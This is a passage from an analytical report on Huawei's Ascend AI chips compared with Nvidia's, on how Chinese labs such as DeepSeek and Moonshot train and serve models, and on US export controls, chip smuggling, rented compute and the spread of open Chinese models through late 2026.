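| Prompt tokens processed per second | 33% |
| Tokens generated per second, at similar speed per user | about 30% |
| Revenue per chip-hour at off-peak prices | 37–46% |

The revenue row has a range because reports give different figures for Nvidia. TecnoAndroid gives about €15 an hour for the 950DT and €41 for Blackwell, while ServerNews' *DeepSeek открыла исходный код DeepInfer* gives 118 yuan (about $17.60) for the 950DT and $38 for a GPU.

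Memory bandwidth, the usual explanation for Ascend's strength in generating text, only partly explains these results. The 950DT generates less text than its bandwidth would suggest and processes prompts faster than its arithmetic speed would. Three 950DTs can now do roughly the inference work of one Blackwell GPU. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had previously put the number at four.

Other companies may not get the same results. 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek V4.1* reports that users have to add their own systems for storing conversations and balancing load.

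### Why training is harder

Training needs far more memory than inference. A common training method stores three 32-bit numbers for each weight: a precise copy of the weight and two running averages that guide its updates. For V4-Pro, these numbers take up about 19 terabytes, while the weights alone take up about 0.8 terabytes at 4 bits each. Engineers therefore have to split the model over hundreds of chips, which must constantly exchange partial results.

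*SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes how the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute gave V4-Pro further training on 910Cs. Communication at first took up 52 percent of the chips' working time. Sending tokens to experts accounted for 8 of those 52 percentage points, and most of the rest came from combining partial results and passing data from one group of layers to the next. The 910C's small memory was therefore a bigger problem than the mixture-of-experts design, because it forced the team to split the model more finely.

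Training also needs kernels that inference doesn't, because the chip has to work backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change. The backward kernel for V4's attention layers took 17 percent of the computing time. While it ran, the chip's vector arithmetic units were busy less than 10 percent of the time, and the chip spent most of the time moving data. Another operation, which only converts numbers between formats, ran 40,063 times in a single training step. The team combined many small operations into larger ones, and an AI agent tuned others.

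Numerical errors can also ruin a run. DeepSeek had sudden jumps in V4's training error, which it traced to extreme values in the expert layers. It limited those values, and after each jump it went back a short way and temporarily chose experts using slightly older weights, which slowed training by about 20 percent while active. On an unfamiliar chip, engineers also have to work out whether such a jump comes from the model, a kernel or a faulty chip. Being able to repeat a calculation and get exactly the same result helps, but ServerNews reports that the two DeepInfer features that guarantee this for inference work only on Nvidia's chips.

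Finally, the whole system has to keep working for months. If each chip fails once in five years on average, a cluster of 6,000 would have a failure about every seven hours. Each failure could stop the run until engineers replaced the chip and restarted from a saved copy.

### Training runs on Ascend

The table lists runs for which Huawei or the developers have published details. The last column gives the share of the chips' peak speed that went into calculations the model needed.

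| Model | Work | Chips | Share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra MoE (Huawei, 2025) | Full training, 718 billion weights | About 6,000 Ascends | 30.0%, up from 18.9% on about 4,000 |
| V4-Flash (DeepSeek, 2026) | Part of the training | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| V4-Pro (Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, 2026) | Further training | 910Cs in CloudMatrix 384 systems | 34.2%, up from 11.7% |
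| V4-Flash (Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, 2026) | Fine-tuning, 800 steps | 128 processors | – |

*Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) is the best evidence that Ascend can train a large model from start to finish. To fit the model to the chip, Huawei simulated about 10,000 designs and chose one with relatively few, wide layers, because Ascend has fast arithmetic relative to its memory bandwidth and links. Huawei also moved some data to the host computers' memory and shifted busy experts between chips. The finished system processed 1.46 million tokens a second. At that rate, training on the 33 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used for V4-Pro would take about 260 days.

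Huawei says the model performs about as well as DeepSeek's R1. Huawei's next model, Pangu Pro MoE, was smaller and needed less communication and memory. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) reports that this and other improvements raised the share of peak speed by a further 35 percent in relative terms.

The institute's 34 percent is a good result for such a complicated model. It is higher than the figure Amazon reported for automatically compiled mixture-of-experts training on Trainium3, but lower than Amazon's figure for hand-written code. The institute's runs provide little evidence about reliability over months. Its 800-step run finished without numerical failures but covered at most 840 million tokens, about 1/38,000 of V4-Flash's original training. The 128 processors are probably only 64 complete 910Cs, since each has 64 gigabytes of memory, half of a 910C's total.

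The best-known failed attempt to train a model on Ascend chips was DeepSeek's. In August 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the company had tried to use them to train R2, its planned successor to R1. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful run, so it went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Ascend for inference. Companies rarely publish failed runs, so there may well have been others.

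The number of chips was probably not the main obstacle for V4. Training takes about six operations per active weight per token, so V4-Pro needed roughly 10<sup>25</sup> operations. About 4,700 Ascend 910Cs running at 34 percent of peak speed could do that in three months. That many chips would fill about a dozen of Huawei's 384-chip systems, and Huawei has deployed more than 1,000 of them. But a lab also needs chips for experiments, and a failed run could put it months behind its competitors.

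### The chips behind Moonshot's models

Moonshot AI, another leading Chinese lab, has not disclosed which chips trained its Kimi K3.1 Pro. It trained Kimi K3, released in July 2026, on Nvidia chips, including Blackwell GPUs that the US bars from sale to Chinese companies, according to a report by The Information cited in Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*. No single Chinese cloud provider had enough of them, so Moonshot combined capacity from at least two.

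*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He did not say how many.

In November, Bloomberg reported on documents showing that Moonshot had agreed to rent 32 B300 servers in China (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). Moonshot disputes the documents. Even if they are genuine, 32 servers with the usual eight GPUs each would provide only about 650 H100e, too little to explain how Moonshot trained a model as large as K3.

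### Which work Ascend has taken over from Nvidia

Ascend now handles a large volume of inference for DeepSeek, though Nvidia's chips still serve some of its users. Other companies can also run published Chinese models, including Moonshot's older Kimi K2.6, on Ascend. But in July Moonshot was running K3 largely on Nvidia's H20s, and customers were waiting up to six months for large servers with Chinese chips. The wait has since grown. Some companies that ordered 950DTs in the autumn won't get them until the second half of 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年*.

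Ascend chips are not yet the main hardware for training leading models. Huawei's Eric Xu said recently that the large 950DT systems intended for training were still in testing and would ship in volume around the end of the year. Industry sources cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) say DeepSeek plans to train its next major model, V5, on Ascend. The Standard's *DeepSeek to use more domestic chips like Huawei for AI training* reports that Liang has told investors that training on Chinese chips is one of the company's biggest strategic bets. If V5 succeeds, it will be much stronger evidence than Pangu that Ascend can train leading models, because DeepSeek, unlike Huawei, doesn't make the chips.

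Even without V5, Ascend chips can help Chinese labs train models by taking over inference, which frees Nvidia chips for training. DeepSeek's planned site in Inner Mongolia will have at least 160,000 950DTs and will at first do mainly inference, according to Hardwareluxx's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*. At 30 to 40 percent of a Blackwell GPU's performance each, 160,000 of these chips could do the inference work of 48,000 to 64,000 Blackwells.

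## US export controls and how long compute leverage lasts

Compute leverage is a government's ability to influence others by granting or denying access to AI chips or the means to make them. The United States has more of it than any other country. American companies design nearly all the leading AI chips, and the Asian factories that make them rely on American technology, so US rules can apply even to chips made in Taiwan for a customer in Singapore. TPUs and Trainium chips barely affect this leverage, but Ascend chips made entirely in China reduce it.

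### The rules in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, first restricted AI chips in October 2022. It has since added limits on memory, foundry services and rented computing power.

| What BIS controls | What needs a licence | Last major change |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | Sending chips above a performance threshold to China and a list of other countries, or to Chinese companies anywhere | November 2026 |
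| HBM | Sending HBM to China, including HBM made outside the US | December 2024 |
| Chipmaking tools | Sending tools to Chinese factories that make advanced chips | December 2024 |
| Foundry services | Shipping advanced chips for a designer that BIS has not cleared | November 2026 |
| Rented computing power | Supplying chips to data centres that rent Chinese companies more than a set amount | November 2026 |

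The December 2024 rule added HBM to the control list and extended US jurisdiction to more goods made abroad, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains. Without that extension, the rule would not have covered most HBM, because Samsung and SK Hynix, which make most of it, are Korean.

The tool controls apply to factories that make "advanced-node" chips. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024), these include logic chips at 16/14 nm or below, flash memory with at least 128 layers, and dense DRAM. HBM consists of DRAM dies, so the DRAM rule also slows China's attempts to make its own HBM. Foreign companies with chip factories in China lost a licence exemption in 2025. According to BIS's *News and Updates*, the agency will let them keep those factories running but not expand or upgrade them.

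The foundry rule addresses how Huawei got millions of dies from TSMC. Foundries and packaging firms must now presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled accelerator, and they need a licence to ship it unless BIS has approved or authorised its designer. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that designers based outside Taiwan and a list of allied countries can't get the easier "authorised" status, so even Israeli designers need individual approval.

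### How the chip threshold works

BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

$$\text{TPP} = \text{trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bit length}$$

An H100 does about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,980 × 8 = 15,840. At 16 bits it is half as fast, which gives the same TPP. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest figure counts.

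A chip needs a licence if its TPP is 4,800 or more, according to Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023). The table applies this threshold to Google's and Amazon's chips, using the makers' published speeds.

| Chip | TPP | Multiple of the threshold | Chips that reach the rental limit of 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,840 | 3.3 | 758 |
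| Google TPU v7 | 36,912 | 7.7 | 325 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 10,672 | 2.2 | 1,124 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 20,136 | 4.2 | 596 |

All four are far above the limit, so a Chinese company that can't buy an H100 can't legally buy a TPU or a Trainium chip instead.

A second test covers smaller chips. It divides a chip's TPP by its die area in square millimetres to get a "performance density". A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also needs a licence if its density is 5.92 or more. Suppose a designer splits a large accelerator into chips with a TPP of 4,000 each, on dies of 400 square millimetres. Each chip is below the first test's threshold of 4,800, but its density is 10, so it still needs a licence. Without this test, a buyer could get the same computing power by wiring together more small chips. A third category covers somewhat weaker chips.

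### The new limit on rented chips

Until November 2026, Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could usually rent them in other countries. BIS had advised years earlier that renting out computing power was not an export, because the customer receives no chip, software or technology.

The new rule, in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. That limit is low, since five of Google's 64-chip TPU cubes nearly reach it. An operator can't avoid it by splitting the chips among several sites, because the rule combines the totals of data centres that work as a single pool. If an operator won't say who its customers are, the supplier has to assume the limit applies. Data centres that already rent to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence.

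The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts some American-linked buyers. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) adds that BIS may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them.

BIS's legal authority over remote access to chips is uncertain. It now maintains that large rentals were already illegal because a 2023 rule banned exports "for an entity" based in China, but National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) says this will surprise many of the companies involved. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over remote access, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign that BIS thought it needed a new law. A data-centre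 company that challenged the rule in court would have a serious argument.

### H200 sales to China

In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The next month BIS stopped presuming it would refuse licences for such sales and began reviewing applications case by case. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* applies this change to the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips that were already on sale in the United States. Google's TPU v7 has more than twice the H200's TPP, so it doesn't qualify for case-by-case review.

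The US allows H200 exports to China only under strict conditions. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that shipments can't exceed half the quantity that US customers receive. An independent laboratory in the US must test the chips, and the government charges a 25 percent tariff when they enter the country for testing. The seller also has to show that the exports won't reduce the production capacity available to American buyers.

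BIS approved the sale of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million that companies had requested, according to House committee figures reported in The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. Tencent's share was 150,000 and Alibaba's 75,000.

Few H200s reached China, mainly because of Beijing. By May the US had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy them, but the companies held back after guidance from their own government. Chinese officials reportedly worried that someone might tamper with the chips in transit through the US (Engadget, *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*). In July BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).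 In August China let in the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, but required each company to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

Nvidia recorded $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper products to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October. At more than $20,000 per chip, that is at most 120,000 chips, or about a seventh of the number approved. Financial Express also cites a Reuters report that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Those would have cost at least $12 billion, so either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of them as sold or the reported number is too high.

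In November Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. China is therefore almost closed to Nvidia's legal sales from both sides. Nvidia loses fairly little for now, because the $2.4 billion was about 2 percent of its data-centre revenue and it can sell every new chip it makes elsewhere.

### Why TPUs and Trainium leave US leverage intact

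Suppose a Malaysian cloud company wants 10,000 accelerators and Nvidia can't deliver them for a year. If Google offers TPUs instead, Nvidia loses a sale but Washington keeps its leverage, because the Malaysian company needs a US licence for either chip. Google also depends on the same foundry, memory makers and lithography machines as Nvidia. More American suppliers mean more sales for BIS to monitor, but a buyer who is refused a licence can't get around the refusal by switching between them.

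The United Arab Emirates shows how Washington can get something in return for access to chips. In July 2026 BIS let the UAE government and certain companies receive advanced chips there without a licence. The UAE reaffirmed a promise to match its own AI investments with investments in American data centres. Its military partnership with the US was another reason for the change, so we can't tell how much leverage the chips alone provided. But no other country could have offered the UAE chips on that scale.

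US export controls also apply to chips designed outside the US if TSMC makes them, because the foundry rule covers them. Where a chip is designed therefore matters less than where the chip and its memory are made.

BIS has no direct way to stop Huawei from selling Ascend chips that use Chinese dies and Chinese memory. The US can only limit how many China makes, mostly through export controls on chipmaking tools, and so far China has made few.

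### The case that the leverage lasts

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that China had about 4.6 million H100e of AI computing power in October 2026, including rented and smuggled chips, according to ServerNews. The institute expected the total to reach 8.8 million in 2027, with US-designed chips providing about 65 percent of it.

China's stock of computing power is growing fast, but the rest of the world's may grow faster. If annual sales keep growing 2.5-fold each year, the world's stock will rise from about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 to 45 million at the end of 2026 and 107 million at the end of 2027. China's share would by then have fallen from about 10 percent to 8 percent. China's forecast stock for 2027 includes 2.8 million H100e of rented chips, and without them its share would be under 6 percent.

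Other estimates for 2026 differ a lot. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put China's total at about 2.8 million H100e in April. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts US computing power at roughly 16 times China's. That ratio can't be based on the same kind of total as the institute's 4.6 million, because 16 times that is about 74 million, far more than all the AI chips sold so far. ServerNews describes the ratio as a comparison of computing power for training.

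Forecasts of Chinese production agree more closely. In June 2026 testimony, David Feith of the Hudson Institute cited an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei would make 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, or 1 to 2 percent of the US total of 6.89 million. Epoch AI's estimate is higher, at just under 4 percent of Nvidia's output, but Epoch expects that figure to fall to about 1 percent by 2028.

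Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, told investors in July that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000, according to leaked comments in Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. He expected the shortage to last at least three years. DeepSeek's plans for Inner Mongolia suggest that its own prospects have since improved, but other customers still face long waits.

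### Whether the controls helped Huawei

A common objection to the controls is that they give Huawei a guaranteed market. Chinese companies that might have bought Nvidia's chips have to buy Ascends, and Huawei can spend the profits on developing better chips. Huang made a similar argument when he lobbied for H200 sales.

The Institute for Progress replies that Beijing would keep up demand for domestic chips anyway, through procurement rules and limits on foreign chips. It also says that Huawei can't meet China's demand, so American chips would add to China's computing power instead of replacing Huawei's Ascend chips.

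Events in 2026 mostly support that reply. When Washington allowed H200 sales, Beijing kept most of the chips out, so Huawei did not need the US ban to keep its customers. More customers would not help Huawei much either, because it mainly lacks memory and good dies.

The controls have probably still sped up China's efforts. They gave Huawei and CXMT a strong reason to develop the HBM that Chinese companies could previously buy from Samsung. How much this matters depends on when China catches up. If it takes until the 2030s, the US will have had years of advantage by then.

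The H200 episode also shows a limit to this leverage. The United States can reduce China's computing power by denying it chips, whether or not Beijing cooperates, but it can trade chips for concessions only if Beijing wants them enough. In 2026 Beijing was willing to do without most of the H200s on offer.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled to China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power at the time, though the range is wide. Indictments and news investigations account for nearly 300,000 H100e, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling.

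Trade records also suggest this. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Two countries' figures for the same trade often differ, but rarely by this much.

Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* describes an indictment that shows how smugglers try to deceive inspectors. In December 2025, a US officer visited a warehouse in Southeast Asia to check on a company's Nvidia servers. The company showed the officer dummy servers with stickers peeled from the real ones. According to the indictment, the company had bought at least $510 million of servers and sent them to China.

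The US had only eight export control officers worldwide in 2025. It expects to have 20 by the end of 2026 and could have 65 a year later if Congress pays for them. More inspections should make smuggling slower and more expensive, but they are unlikely to stop it, because Nvidia sells its chips to server makers, who resell them. *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), a German article for investors, reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips and that no single company could stop it.

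### Rented chips

The Institute for Progress estimates that remote access supplies about a quarter of China's computing power, while ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the share at about a fifth. Remote access matters more for training leading models, because the rented chips are in large, modern clusters. ChinaTalk estimates that these chips make up a third of the computing power China can use for such training, or about 1.2 million H100 equivalents. Most of the overseas capacity that analysts can link to Chinese tenants is at three sites in Johor, in southern Malaysia.

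These rentals gave China computing power that the US had a way to take away. Malaysian operators can cut off a tenant, and some operators' contracts let them do so if US rules changed. Chips already in China keep working whatever BIS decides. Even before the new rule, Oracle cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after US officials raised concerns.

ChinaTalk measures the rule's effect by how much later China reaches a given amount of computing power for frontier training. In its model, the delay by the end of 2028 grows by a bit more than a month for every 10 percentage points of China's rented capacity that the rule blocks. Blocking half of that capacity would cause a delay of five to six months.

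The exemptions could reduce that a lot. Operators need no licence for chips used only for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the videos or products a user sees. The company that runs the two largest Johor sites gets 69 percent of its revenue from a customer with a short-video platform, probably ByteDance. ByteDance runs recommender systems but also develops AI models, and an inspector can't easily tell which a chip is being used for. The rule also doesn't cover data centres inside the United States.

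Enforcement also depends on politics. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang as chief executive on 23 November, 11 days after he left, and Trump took credit for the decision, according to WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. Congress is still investigating the suspected diversion of Nvidia's chips to China. An administration that wants Nvidia to succeed may be slow to punish the company's customers, though the publicity makes violations harder to ignore.

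If the rule works, it will ease the shortage slightly for everyone else. Operators in Malaysia are already looking for American customers. The 1.2 million H100e is about what Anthropic used in December 2025, so it would greatly help one or two labs, but it is less than 3 percent of the world's stock. Some small operators may instead smuggle their chips into China, where they are worth more.

### Chinese exports and open models

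Huawei could in theory sell accelerators to countries that the US refuses to supply. But it can't fill its orders at home, and each Ascend chip it exports leaves one fewer for Chinese labs. Huawei is unlikely to export enough to weaken US leverage outside China until China makes much more HBM.

Chinese AI models spread more easily, because anyone can download their weights. According to 80,000 Hours, China's best models do about as well on dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. Sebastian Raschka estimates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is only about three months behind the best public closed models. A country without access to Claude or GPT can therefore still get a good model, but it needs chips to run it for many users.

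The gap is surprisingly small if computing power matters so much. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given result about sixfold a year. If China's chip supply also grows 2.5-fold a year, the two together make up a 15-fold deficit in one year. A country with a sixteenth of its rival's computing power should therefore be about a year behind, but China is about six months behind, or less.

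Part of the explanation may be distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chinese labs can also learn from published research and put a larger share of their chips into a single training run. The labs that trained Kimi K3 and several other leading Chinese models appear to have used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so the gap doesn't show what they could do with Chinese chips alone.

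Fast algorithmic progress makes it hard to keep any particular AI capability from China for long. If training becomes six times more efficient each year, a model that takes 100,000 H100e to train this year would take about 17,000 next year and 2,800 the year after, which one of Huawei's Atlas 950 systems could provide.

Matching the best models is harder, because American labs use the same gains to build better ones. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities. But he called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since labs need it to test new ideas. Copied models also take many chips to run at scale, according to ChinaTalk. So the US can probably keep a lead at the frontier for as long as China is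 short of chips, but it can delay China's access to any given ability by only a year or two.

The value of even that lead depends on what China wants. The researcher Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers and companies focus more on efficient models, widespread use of AI, and robots and other physical applications than on building the most advanced system. Chip controls slow those efforts less than they slow frontier training. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian warns against treating every Chinese advantage as evidence that China is catching up at the frontier. She argues that many such claims confuse plans with achievements, or resources with useful capabilities.

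### Who else has leverage

The US could not enforce its controls without TSMC, the Korean memory makers and the Dutch toolmaker ASML. If Taiwan, South Korea or the Netherlands blocked exports from one of these companies, it would hurt production of Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips as well as Nvidia's GPUs.

None of the three could easily use that power against Washington. TSMC needs ASML's machines, and its largest AI customers are American. A government that cut off the supply would badly damage its own leading company. The US also has a lot of influence over these firms. Soon after the new foundry rule, TSMC and Samsung began pausing shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and Chinese phone makers, according to a Financial Times report cited by ChinaTalk.

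But these companies can weaken the controls by checking their customers less carefully or by selling quickly before a rule takes effect. Huawei built many of its Ascends from dies and HBM that TSMC and Samsung supplied in these ways. Both had good commercial reasons to sell, and the Korean memory makers also have factories in China to protect.

American companies have leverage that doesn't require a licence decision. While chips are scarce, a government that wants accelerators needs both Washington's permission and a place in a supplier's queue. The alternatives to Nvidia matter here because a friendly country that Nvidia puts at the back of the queue can ask Google, Amazon or AMD instead.
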